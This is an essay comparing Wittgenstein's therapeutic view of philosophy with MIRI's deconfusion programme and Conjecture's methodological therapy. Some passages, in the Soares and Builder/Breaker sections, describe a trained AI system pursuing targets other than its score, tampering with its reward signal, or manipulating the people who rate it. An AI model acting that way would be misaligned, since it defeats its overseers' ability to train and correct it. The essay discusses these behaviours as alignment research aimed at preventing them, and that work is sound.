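# Wittgenstein's philosophy as therapy and deconfusion in AI alignment research

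## What did Wittgenstein mean by treating a philosophical problem?

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, held in his later work that philosophical problems come from confusions about our own words, and that the right response is to make the problems disappear. Two projects in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, sound much like his approach. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of alignment, described "deconfusion" research in 2018. Adam Shimi and colleagues at the alignment company Conjecture proposed "methodological therapy" in 2022.

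The main text on Wittgenstein's treatment of philosophical problems is his *Philosophical Investigations*, a book of numbered remarks. He wrote a preface for it in January 1945, and it was published in 1953, after his death. Scholars call this work "later" to separate it from the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, finished in 1918, in which he tried to dispose of the problems of philosophy all at once with a general account of what a proposition is.

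### Losing one's way among familiar words

Wittgenstein writes in §123 that a philosophical problem has the form "I don't know my way about". Being lost in this sense differs from lacking a fact, which one can go and find. Simons, in *Philosophical Investigations §123*, distinguishes being lost in a strange city from being lost in one's own living room during a power cut. On Simons's account, Wittgenstein means the second, because there is always an everyday use of the words to go back to. We use "time" and "know" without trouble all day, but get lost when we stop to ask what time or knowledge is.

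We often go astray because the forms of our language give us a "picture", a model of how things must be. "A picture held us captive", Wittgenstein writes in §115, and he adds that we could not get outside it because it lay in our language. Nouns are the standard example. "Time" is a noun like "table", so it seems to name a thing, and we can then ask when that thing came into being. Moyal-Sharrock (2017), in *The Myth of the Quietist Wittgenstein*, recalls his remark that a god of time ought to astonish us as much as a god of negation would. She thinks the same move from noun to thing has done real damage with "mind", "memory" and "consciousness".

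Wittgenstein called what we lose sight of "grammar", by which he meant more than syntax. A word's grammar, in his sense, is the set of mostly unstated rules for how people use it in some practice, and so for what it makes sense to say with it. One of his examples, which Moyal-Sharrock discusses, compares love and pain. We put love to the test, and may say that a love that faded quickly was never true love, but nobody says that a pain wasn't true pain because it went away quickly. This difference is part of what we count as love and as pain, not something people discovered by studying those who were in love or in pain. A theorist who overlooks it may mistakenly treat love as a sensation.

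### The treatment

The treatment starts by ruling out explanations and hypotheses. According to §109, philosophers must only describe. Wittgenstein thought that they constantly copy the method of science, inventing hidden entities to account for whatever puzzles them. But if the trouble is disorientation, new information will not cure it, so the philosopher has to arrange what we have known all along.

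Wittgenstein describes how words are used. In §116 he says that when philosophers take a word such as "knowledge" or "object" and try to grasp the essence of the thing, we should ask whether anyone ever actually uses the word that way in the language where it is at home, and then bring it back to its everyday use. *On Wittgenstein's Comparison of Philosophical Methods to Therapies* (De Mesel, 2015) uses a short example from §47, the question "Is this object composite?" A chessboard consists of sixty-four squares, or of two colours and a pattern, depending on what one counts as a part. Until that is settled, the question has no answer. The proper reply is "that depends on what you mean by composite", which Wittgenstein calls a rejection of the question.

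Such replies are made up of reminders (§127) of things any competent speaker already knows but has momentarily overlooked. *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy* (Spiegel, 2026) gives the example of the builders in §2, whose whole language consists of calls such as "slab" and "pillar" that tell an assistant which stone to fetch. Suppose someone is convinced that a word can have meaning only if it is connected to an object in the mind. Without offering a rival theory of meaning, the example reminds them that words can have a clear use in a shared activity even though no one mentions inner objects. Their conviction that things *must* be otherwise then weakens somewhat.

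In §464 Wittgenstein says he aims to teach the reader to pass from disguised nonsense to patent nonsense. A confused question seems to make sense because it has the same form as sensible ones. The philosopher spells out what the question would have to mean until the asker sees that he has given it no sense and can stop asking it. In §133 Wittgenstein says he wants complete clarity, which "simply means that the philosophical problems should completely disappear". To dissolve a question in this sense is to remove the confusion that made it seem to need an answer, without refuting the asker. In §255 he therefore compares a philosopher's treatment of a question to the treatment of an illness.

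None of this amounts to a step-by-step procedure. In §133 Wittgenstein denies that there is one philosophical method and speaks instead of methods, "like different therapies". De Mesel agrees that there are several and doubts that anyone could write a handbook for them, since they have to be learned from examples.

### Augustine and the measuring of time

In the *Blue Book*, a set of notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein discusses a puzzle from Augustine's *Confessions*, written around the year 400. We measure time constantly, as when we say that one speech lasted twice as long as another. Yet measuring time seems impossible, because there is never anything before us that has a length. The past is gone, the future is not yet here, and the present has no length, since any stretch of it, however short, divides into a part already over and a part still to come.

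A philosopher who takes the puzzle at face value will build a theory. He may argue that the past still exists in some way, or that we really measure an impression left in the mind, which was roughly Augustine's own answer. Wittgenstein instead looks at the word "measure". He suggests that Augustine is thinking of how we measure a length, such as the distance between two marks on a band that moves past us while we can see only a tiny part of it. We would ordinarily hold a ruler against both marks at once, but here the first mark has gone by the time the second comes into view. Augustine has the same complaint about the hour. The part of the band that has passed is the past, the part still to arrive is the future, and the visible strip shrinks until it is the present.

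Wittgenstein solves the puzzle by comparing the grammar of "measure" as we apply it to the band with its grammar as we apply it to time. People measure the length of a speech by looking at a clock when it begins and again when it ends, and taking the difference. They don't need the beginning and the end to be present together, or think the result defective because the beginning is over. Augustine took the requirement that both ends be present at once from measuring with a ruler and applied it to measuring time, where it had never belonged. Spelling out his demand turns disguised nonsense into patent nonsense, because an hour whose minutes were all present together, so that one could lay something alongside it, would not be an hour. Wittgenstein offers no theory of time, and he doesn't treat the mistake as stupid. He attributes the difficulty to the fascination that an analogy between two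 similar structures in our language can exert on us.

This disposes of one argument about time, but perhaps not of every philosophical question about it. The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Moyal-Sharrock quotes, objects that people who ask whether time flows are grappling with how our experience of time relates to the account of time in physics, and that this is no disease of the intellect. She replies that Wittgenstein would not have objected to that question, and that his target was the confusion of treating time as a thing. Her reading of Wittgenstein seems right, but it concedes something to Crane. Someone has to judge, case by case, whether a puzzling question is confused or merely hard, and the method offers no way to tell before trying the treatment.

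### The comparison with psychoanalysis

In the early 1930s Wittgenstein compared his method with Sigmund Freud's. Read and Hutchinson collect the main remarks in *Therapy*. In a dictation meant for Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, Wittgenstein said that a simile working in the unconscious becomes harmless once someone articulates it. The travelling band is such a simile. It influences Augustine's argument only until he recognises it as a comparison. He can then see that he never had to think of time that way.

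The patient also has to recognise the simile as his own. In the *Big Typescript*, a long manuscript of the same period, Wittgenstein wrote that we can convict someone of a mistake only if he acknowledges our wording as the correct expression of what he was thinking, and beside this he put "Psychoanalysis" in brackets. Elsewhere he remarked that one can determine the grammar of a language only with the consent of a speaker, whereas one can determine the orbits of the stars without the stars' consent. So if Augustine said that nothing like a moving band had entered his thinking, Wittgenstein would have to withdraw the diagnosis and propose another.

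Spiegel finds the idea of resistance in both men: a patient may fight off what would help him, and a thinker may cling to a picture because it organises his view of the world. If agreement is the test of a diagnosis, a refusal should count against it, but a refusal shows little if it may only be resistance. Wittgenstein seems to have left no rule for distinguishing an honest refusal from a stubborn one.

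Wittgenstein did not adopt Freud's theory of the mind, which he regarded as a powerful myth, and he told his friend Norman Malcolm that their techniques were different. Spiegel adds that a philosopher can treat himself, while a psychoanalyst must treat someone else, and that Freud hoped for general laws, while Wittgenstein went case by case. De Mesel cites a study that dates all of Wittgenstein's explicit comparisons between philosophy and psychoanalysis to between 1930 and 1938, and points out that Freud's name does not occur in the *Investigations*.

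### How literally to take "therapy"

Read and Hutchinson take the word "treatment" almost literally. On their reading, philosophical problems are mental disturbances that people feel deeply, so the treatment has to address the person and his whole way of engaging with the world. The person is also the final authority on whether it has worked. This reading makes good sense of Wittgenstein's demand for consent and of all his talk of torment, craving and temptation.

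De Mesel objects that a question cannot be a disorder, and that Wittgenstein, a careful writer, qualified the comparison with "like" or "as it were". Wittgenstein explicitly mentions therapy only in §133 in all his papers, and nothing there requires *psycho*therapy; a treatment for the body would fit the comparison as well. The patients are people with muddled concepts, not a special class of sick philosophers. During the Second World War, for example, Wittgenstein helped a group of doctors clarify their concept of "shock". The treatment removes a question but not the urge to misunderstand, which comes with having a language, so new confusions will arise and philosophy will not end.

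De Mesel's reading fits the text of the *Investigations* better, because the explicit remarks that Read and Hutchinson rely on most come from the early 1930s. The part of their reading that still holds is the requirement of consent. It makes sense even if there is no illness, because if the trouble lies in how someone is using a word, he has a say in what he meant by it.

Jacquette (2014), in *Later Wittgenstein's Anti-Philosophical Therapy*, proposes that the patient is language rather than the person. He argues that a drug that dulled our interest in philosophy would end the distress but leave the problem for the next person. Wittgenstein's remark that the picture "lay in our language" seems to support this. But Wittgenstein also said in §98 that our language is in order as it is, and De Mesel uses this against Jacquette to argue that the fault is in how we read our language.

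Jacquette's criticism of Wittgenstein himself is harder to answer. In §23 Wittgenstein lists things people do with words, including giving orders, translating, cursing and praying, but he leaves out asking philosophical questions. Yet people have done philosophy for as long as they have done many of these other things. It has its own rules and expectations, and it has helped to shape the sciences. Wittgenstein never examines that practice as patiently as he examines how grocers and builders use words. He assumes that it has no legitimate use of words to examine, and so, Jacquette concludes, he is in the grip of a picture too. The charge is serious if Wittgenstein meant to abolish all philosophy. If he worked one question at a time, as De Mesel holds, he did not need to make that assumption about philosophy as a whole, though he would still need to argue in each case that the philosopher's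 use of a word is idle.

Hardly anyone now denies that Wittgenstein's later work has therapeutic aims, but interpreters disagree about what else it contains. Simons criticises a line of interpreters, from Wittgenstein's one-time collaborator Friedrich Waismann through Gordon Baker to Read, who think the whole point is to free people from restrictive pictures by showing them other ones. Wittgenstein asks, for example, why it sounds odd to say that someone felt deep grief for a second. On the view Simons criticises, the question only loosens one picture of grief by supplying another. Simons answers that the question reminds us of something true about grief, that it is a pattern in a life and cannot fit into a second. Spiegel reports Oskari Kuusela's argument that dissolving a problem always involves offering another way of looking at the matter, much as Copernicus rearranged observations that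 astronomers already had.

Moyal-Sharrock goes furthest in this direction. She rejects the "quietist" Wittgenstein, who removes confusions and then has nothing to add, and she can point to pages where he classifies psychological concepts: emotions and sensations both last for a time, but only sensations have a place in the body. She argues that he also wanted to change how scientists work. He wrote that during an investigation we say many things whose function we do not understand, because "our mouth simply runs", and that we have to sort through them afterwards. A psychologist who thinks of memory as a store, for example, may spend years looking for the place where memories are kept. Much of her evidence comes from his late notes on psychology, which he did not prepare for publication, and De Mesel would give those less weight than the *Investigations*. But De Mesel agrees that clarifying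 a concept can help the scientists who use it, and cites §126, where Wittgenstein says the name "philosophy" might be given to what is possible *before* all new discoveries and inventions.

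## What is deconfusion, and what did MIRI achieve with it?

Deconfusion is Nate Soares's name for work that lets people think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He explained the idea in 2018, but another MIRI researcher had described something close to it ten years earlier.

### Dissolving the question of free will

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, complains in *Dissolving the Question* (2008) that philosophers try to answer whatever question they meet. His example is free will. Some philosophers argue for it or against it, perhaps after defining the term precisely. Others try to show that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences. Yudkowsky thinks they all stop too early, because even a proof that free will is impossible would not explain why people feel they have it. He asks the reader to find the mental process that produces this feeling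 and describe it step by step, without taking a side in the debate.

He had already tried this on an easier question, whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. People who argue about it agree that the tree sends vibrations through the air and that nobody hears anything. They expect the same observations, but the question still feels open. To explain why, Yudkowsky sketches a simple neural network in which the outer units stand for a thing's observable properties and a central unit stands for its category. The central unit is a useful computational shortcut, but it can remain undecided even when the value of every outer unit is known. He argues that the question feels open because a unit like this is still undecided, and that someone who understands this in detail has nothing left to ask.

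Yudkowsky admits that the network is only a metaphor. It shows what a finished explanation would look like but does not establish that brains work this way. He thinks the experience of having dissolved a question is unmistakable, but he grants that people often believe they have finished when they have only refuted a mistake. So one person's sense of having finished cannot settle the matter for anyone else. Yudkowsky does not name Wittgenstein, but in 2021 a review of the *Investigations* on LessWrong, a forum he founded, linked to his post.

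### Soares's case for deconfusion

Soares wrote MIRI's *2018 Update* with other staff to explain the institute's research and recruit engineers. His examples of "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" include what the best mathematicians of 1700 thought about infinity, and conversations about dangerous AI in 1998, which he remembers going in circles. People said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that we could just unplug the machine. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip those conversations by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, because one person's deconfusion can pass to others. However, some of what Soares counts as deconfusion is the ordinary correction of mistakes. The remark about the economy may depend on an unclear word, but "we could just unplug it" is a clear claim that is false if Soares is right about AI.

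Soares does not mention Wittgenstein in the post or its footnotes. He takes his models from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena in the nineteenth century, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it and, in Soares's telling, reduced those pages to three lines. Physicists could then share the ideas accurately and build on them. Soares hopes that MIRI's intuitions about AI will be formalized in the same way, though he doubts that they will compress as well as Faraday's. But Faraday's intuition was right, and people remember such cases better than the intuitions that came to nothing. The example therefore shows that an intuition like his can lead to a mathematical theory, but not how often that happens.

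Soares argues that alignment needs deconfusion because the more powerful the optimization, the more precisely researchers have to aim it, and he suspects that nobody has concepts precise enough to do this. "Optimization" is, roughly, the search for whatever best achieves some target, and "aiming" is getting a system to pursue the target one has chosen. As evidence, he says that if someone pressed him to explain either word, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense.

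This matters more because people can build powerful AI while confused. Evolution had no concepts, yet it produced human intelligence. It selected for passing on genes, but the resulting brains pursue things that only tended to go along with that, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting a system in whatever direction improves its score. This could likewise produce a system whose own targets differ from the score.

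Soares also asks what it takes for a system to reason about the real world, a question that he cannot yet state properly. Some alignment problems arise only once a system can do this. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go, were never going to take over the world, partly because they reasoned only about a board. A system's hypotheses need not include the true physics, since ancient people reasoned about the world well enough without it. If the system needs a small inner model of reality, researchers have to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that these questions are confused too, and concludes that researchers cannot yet name the alignment problem precisely. The example is better evidence than his own discomfort, because readers can try the question for themselves.

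Some of the confusion may have a simpler source. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Bensinger's LessWrong link to Soares's post, John_Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses. It can mean finding the maximum or minimum of a mathematical function, or it can mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Separating these senses takes no new theory, but it isn't enough to determine when a system trained by the first kind of optimization will start doing the second, which is much of what Soares wanted to know.

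### Logical induction

MIRI's clearest example of deconfusion is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. For example, nobody has computed the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what one already accepts. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the probability has to be 1 or 0, even though nobody knows which. Mathematicians often say "probably" about unproved conjectures, but Soares writes that until a few years before his post, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities sensibly, even in principle.

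The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market that has a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on a given day, between $0 and $1, is the statement's probability on that day. Each day, the list of proved statements grows and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any trading rule that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute such prices.

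Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for distant digits of π. A trader could sell each share and would have to pay out a dollar only about one time in ten. It would gain 40 cents a share on average, and it could bound its losses by limiting how many bets it had open at once. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices have to settle near the sensible person's answer of 10 cents, unless some quick rule predicts the digits.

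The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Soares says that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction and aren't supposed to, and he regards it as only a partial answer to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works. He valued having a theory of such reasoning at all, since MIRI had once been unable to write one down, and no particular algorithm or theorem in the paper excited him. He complains that no AI venue would welcome a paper reporting that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less so, partly because the new insight tends to sound obvious once stated. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists made a similar ranking in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solutions a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics. Soares wanted understanding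 for the sake of safe AI, so his ranking also depends on whether the understanding helps with that.

### Builder and breaker

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, suggests a procedure for deciding which concept to work on. He took it from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The procedure is a cooperative game with two roles, and one person can play both.

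The Builder opens with a plan for safe AI and an argument that it would work, using as few assumptions as possible and stating each one. The Breaker then looks for a counterexample, which is a plausible situation where either an assumption fails or all the assumptions hold and the outcome is still bad. The Builder answers by filling in the argument or adding an assumption that rules the case out, and the Breaker tries again. Plans and objections start out informal and become more technical as the players discard the obvious failures. The players also notice that certain words keep coming up, and that they cannot judge the plan until those words are clearer. Demski's examples are "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". The players try to define such words technically, and check whether the definitions depend on other words that are just as unclear.

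Suppose the Builder proposes to train a system by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. The Breaker replies that the rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. The system may have learned to do what people want, or to get rewards, in which case it might tamper with the reward signal. The Builder could also let people rate imagined situations and give low ratings to those in which the system has tampered with the signal. Demski thinks this helps considerably, but the Breaker can still answer that the system might manipulate the raters. The Breaker's point is that the rewards cannot rule out these possibilities, and Demski stresses that this is not a prediction that they will happen.

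An answer can be useful without capturing a concept perfectly. Demski's example is the quantilizer, a design for a system that starts from a range of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them, rather than simply taking the highest-scoring action it can find. Its expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of picking at random from the whole range, or a hundred times when q is 1%. The guarantee weakens as q shrinks and the system optimizes harder, but it quantifies "too much optimization" with the kind of precision Soares had asked for.

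Unlike Soares's post, Demski's procedure ties the choice of concept to a plan that needs it. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the procedure can push researchers toward a narrow set of contorted solutions.

### Does less confusion make AI safer?

Soares had explained only briefly how clearer concepts would make AI safer, saying that they would give future developers an unobstructed view of the problem. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed the debate over MIRI's agent foundations research, also called highly reliable agent designs. They write that the specific way it helps with alignment "has been vague", and that its defenders gave several different reasons for doing it.

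According to the deconfusion argument, becoming less confused about minds and agency would help people avoid, detect and fix safety problems, and there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without it. Other defenders went further and promised a precise theory of agency that people could use to build a safe agent from scratch, or to predict what any AI system would do. The deconfusion argument does not depend on such a theory, since being much less confused might be enough.

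Rice and Manheim report two replies. Richard Ngo pointed out that other research reduces confusion too, including work on the safety of machine-learning systems, so MIRI's mathematics may not be the best way to do that. Rohin Shah objected that an imprecise theory is not enough to help with alignment. Rice and Manheim illustrate his objection with economics, where a precise theory would let economists reason from individual preferences through markets to inflation and recessions, whereas an imprecise one would be reliable for only one step. A theory of agency would have to stay reliable over several such steps to be of much use in understanding a trained neural network.

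Shah's objection is harder to answer. The deconfusion argument is easy to accept because it claims so little, but a clearer way of talking about agents might not change what an engineer does. Logical induction is a precise theory, but Soares himself says that machine-learning researchers had no use for it.

The same doubt arose inside MIRI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discuss the year Kwa spent there, from September 2022, in a small team that Soares loosely guided. The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day, one week out of every six. Kwa says the project's theory of change, its account of how the work would lead to its goal, was unclear, and the project produced too few concrete problems. The team therefore had little way of knowing whether it was making progress. It dropped most research directions within days or months because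 they proved intractable or irrelevant.

Kwa also describes Soares's method, in which the researcher takes two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practised on free will, which Yudkowsky had set as homework fifteen years earlier. In their example, Asher drives past a cliff and feels that swerving off it was possible, but in a deterministic universe it was not. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could" and saw no exciting conflict in it. He felt competent at the second half of the method, which he considers more or less normal research, but he never learned how Soares found fruitful pairs of intuitions.

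Others on the team defended the work. Jeremy Gillen said that he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and that turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. For example, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He built one on paper, but Peter Barnett noticed that it could not plan to gather evidence. To fix this, Gillen had to let the agent model its own future planning, which led him to some of the problems behind MIRI's earlier work, including logical induction. He understood that work much better afterwards, though he had found nothing new to other people. Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at seeing why alignment proposals fail.

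Vivek Hebbar said his problem was concrete enough to work on without a formal definition. He added that one person can have a good enough sense of such a problem to make progress and still be unable to convey it to anyone else. Faraday was in this position. This limits Soares's claim that deconfusion passes from person to person, because it may do so only once someone has formalised it.

Soares skimmed the exchange afterwards and replied that he had been reluctant to give the group much attention, and had told them so. He said that if he saw a way to solve alignment with concrete experiments on a small language model, he would be doing them.

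A year's work by a few inexperienced people cannot show that deconfusion fails, and Kwa blames inexperience, poor communication with Soares, and the method. But even Gillen calls the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. The benefits that he and Barnett report are improvements in their own judgement, which would make AI safer only if they reached the people who build it.

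Kwa came to think that alignment research may need more data before it needs more deconfusion. He gives the example of biology, where John von Neumann and others tried to work out heredity from first principles, but X-ray images revealed the structure of DNA. Theory also contributed to that discovery, though. In a 1944 book, Erwin Schrödinger had argued on theoretical grounds that the hereditary material must be a crystal without a repeating pattern, and Francis Crick and James Watson both said the book had influenced them.

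### What became of the programme

Outsiders largely had to take the MIRI staff's word that they had become less confused, because in 2018 the institute decided to keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares argued that half-confused ideas were of little use to others and that researchers thought more freely in private. He also worried that a good theory of optimization might help people build more powerful AI. Some insights would carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, gives an upper and a lower bound for each result, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't speed up any calculation. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat but was central to discovering methods that can. Since nobody could tell in advance what an insight would lead to, he preferred to wait. He expected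 the policy to make it harder for MIRI to get recruits, feedback and funding.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". This research, begun in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His verdict applied to only part of MIRI's deconfusion work. That year Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation.

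By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that the field would make progress quickly enough, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had given them more hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. One commenter asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time for research would stop sponsoring the research. Someone on MIRI's side replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although it was good that the work existed. Demski (2024) wrote in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, that he had been out of a job for just over a month.

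MIRI has kept to the new course. In its 2025 fundraiser, it listed alignment publications among the past work that donations had funded, and governance research and a book among the more recent work. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and six new papers by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In August and September 2026, that team wrote on the *MIRI TGT Blog* about verifying how people use computing power and whether society would respond to warning signs of an AI catastrophe. The latest posts on MIRI's updates page in early November 2026 were all about policy, communication or governance research.

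People still use the word "deconfusion" on LessWrong. The site's *Deconfusion* tag covers both the branch of alignment research that Soares described and similar work in any domain. Adam Shimi offered his own definition there in 2021.

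## What does Adam Shimi's methodological therapy treat?

In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) proposed therapy for research habits. Someone may assume, for instance, that she has to prove a mathematical statement to find out whether it is true, and no longer notice that she is assuming it. Shimi came to the proposal through deconfusion, which he had tried to define for himself a year earlier.

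### Deconfusion with an application in mind

Shimi's doctoral thesis, on the theory of distributed computing, puzzled his colleagues. In it he worked out how an existing formalism simplified the models other researchers used, and what it lost by doing so. He later decided that this had been deconfusion in Soares's sense. In 2021 he redefined deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing an idea to better understood ones, "with an application in mind".

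The application can be anything, even curiosity, but it determines what counts as success. Shimi looks for a version of a concept that helps with the application, not for the concept's essence. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system will resist being switched off may need a different notion of "goal" from a biologist describing a bacterium.

Shimi gives six signs of confusion, which the word "goal" can illustrate. A researcher may say one day that a chess program has goals and deny it the next, or have so many intuitions about goals that she can't find what they have in common. She may switch between a weak and a strong sense of the word without noticing, or have firm intuitions about people's goals but be unable to apply them to most machines. Two researchers may argue for hours without finding the point on which they disagree. Or the available words may seem to draw distinctions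 in the wrong places. Shimi excludes people who merely haven't studied the textbook yet.

He also describes three kinds of tool. A "handle" is the finished explanation of a concept in clearer terms. It can be a formal definition, or a list of examples or even a story if that is enough for the application. A "language" is a set of concepts people can use to build handles. One of Shimi's examples is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper that split alignment into two problems: choosing the right target to train a system towards, and getting the trained system to adopt that target.

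A "translation" links the confusing idea to a field that people understand better. Shimi had no example from alignment at first but later supplied one involving Goodhart's law. According to this law, when people optimize hard for a stand-in for what they want, the stand-in and the real aim diverge. Shimi argues that the law should apply even if human values keep changing, though one might object that there is then no fixed aim to miss. He uses a form of argument from computer science: if an easier problem is already hard, so is a harder one. Hitting a moving target seems harder than hitting a fixed one. He grants that people can dispute which problem is harder, but they can do that without first settling whether anyone has "true" values.

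Shimi thinks deconfusion is easier to check than most formal theory, because one can ask whether a handle fits the original intuitions and whether it helps with the application. But the check is only as strict as the application, and if curiosity counts as an application, a handle may pass simply because it satisfies the curious person. Shimi applied the test to his own account of deconfusion, and after talking to Soares he gave up the title "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'" because the account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

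In the same year, Shimi warned against formalizing too soon. He said that people with mathematical training, himself included, feel they are really working only when they have formulas. They rush to a definition and study its properties, forgetting the idea they wanted it to capture. Shimi had made this mistake with goal-directedness, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth had pointed it out. Mathematicians may also choose a definition because it is elegant, sophisticated or very general, when a plainer one would be more accurate.

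Shimi's remedy is to keep going back to the intuitions and the applications. Wentworth added that he rarely expects to understand a concept properly from fewer than three applications, which should be as different as possible. Shimi advised readers from philosophy and social science, who often distrust formulas, to do the opposite and try more mathematical models.

### Conceptual engineering and Carnap's explication

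Philosophers already called reshaping concepts to suit a purpose "conceptual engineering". *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) collects work on the subject, which Cappelen defines as assessing the devices we use to represent things, proposing improvements, and trying to put them into effect.

Shimi saw that deconfusion resembles conceptual engineering, but gave four reasons for not using that name. First, he thought conceptual engineering covers making handles but not languages or translations. Second, a story about how alignment might fail can be a handle, but few people would call writing one engineering. Third, some alignment researchers already said "deconfusion". Fourth, philosophers had argued about conceptual engineering for so long that the term had associations he did not want, whereas for deconfusion everyone pointed to a single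 post by Soares. Only the first reason would be a real difference between the two activities, since the others are about the label. But it is doubtful, because Cappelen's definition is not limited to single concepts, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had been building whole systems of concepts decades earlier.

Carnap's method of "explication" replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose in some context. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other three aims allow. All four are matters of degree, and some similarity can be given up for the others. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday concept had included them,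 because the narrower concept was more useful in their research.

Carnap's treatment of "confirmation" shows how an explication can remove a confusion. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap distinguished two concepts. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, such as 90%. E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows. Treating the two concepts as one is a clear case of sliding between two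 senses of a word, which is one of Shimi's six signs.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, thinks that philosophers have made the objection sound cruder than it is. On his reading, Strawson holds that a philosophical problem often arises when an argument looks sound but its conclusion looks unacceptable. Solving the problem requires explaining both what went wrong and why the argument seemed right. For example, an object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and it seems to follow that the object is really neither. Physicists can replace "warmer" with "temperature", which they measure with a thermometer and use in exact laws, but the new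 concept does not solve the puzzle, which was about how things feel.

Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, which a more precise language can expose, and that if a problem then disappears, it was never genuine. He also denied a sharp boundary between ordinary and constructed languages, since precise ways of speaking developed gradually. His reply works for confirmation, where ambiguity produced the paradox, but he would have to show that ambiguity also produces each new problem. The puzzle about warmth does not seem to arise that way.

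Shimi's insistence on an application makes the objection easier to manage. An engineer who needs a measure of how hard a system is optimizing may not care whether it matches what people ordinarily mean by "optimizing". But if the application is to relieve someone's puzzlement, a new definition can miss the point in the way Strawson described.

### The interviews and the proposal

By 2022 Shimi was running a small team at Conjecture that studied epistemology, or how people produce knowledge. He thought alignment researchers needed unusual methods because they were working on a problem in a technology that did not exist yet, so they could not simply experiment on it. He developed methodological therapy with Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Teixeira contributed the interviews and the focus on patterns in researchers' minds, and Clothiaux widened the range of alternative methods.

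The team interviewed Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski, Steve Byrnes, some of Conjecture's own researchers, and participants in Refine, Conjecture's incubator for new alignment researchers. They asked the interviewees about bottlenecks and how they spent their time. The interviewees often described four activities as difficult and resource-intensive, listed here by how often they came up: running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems.

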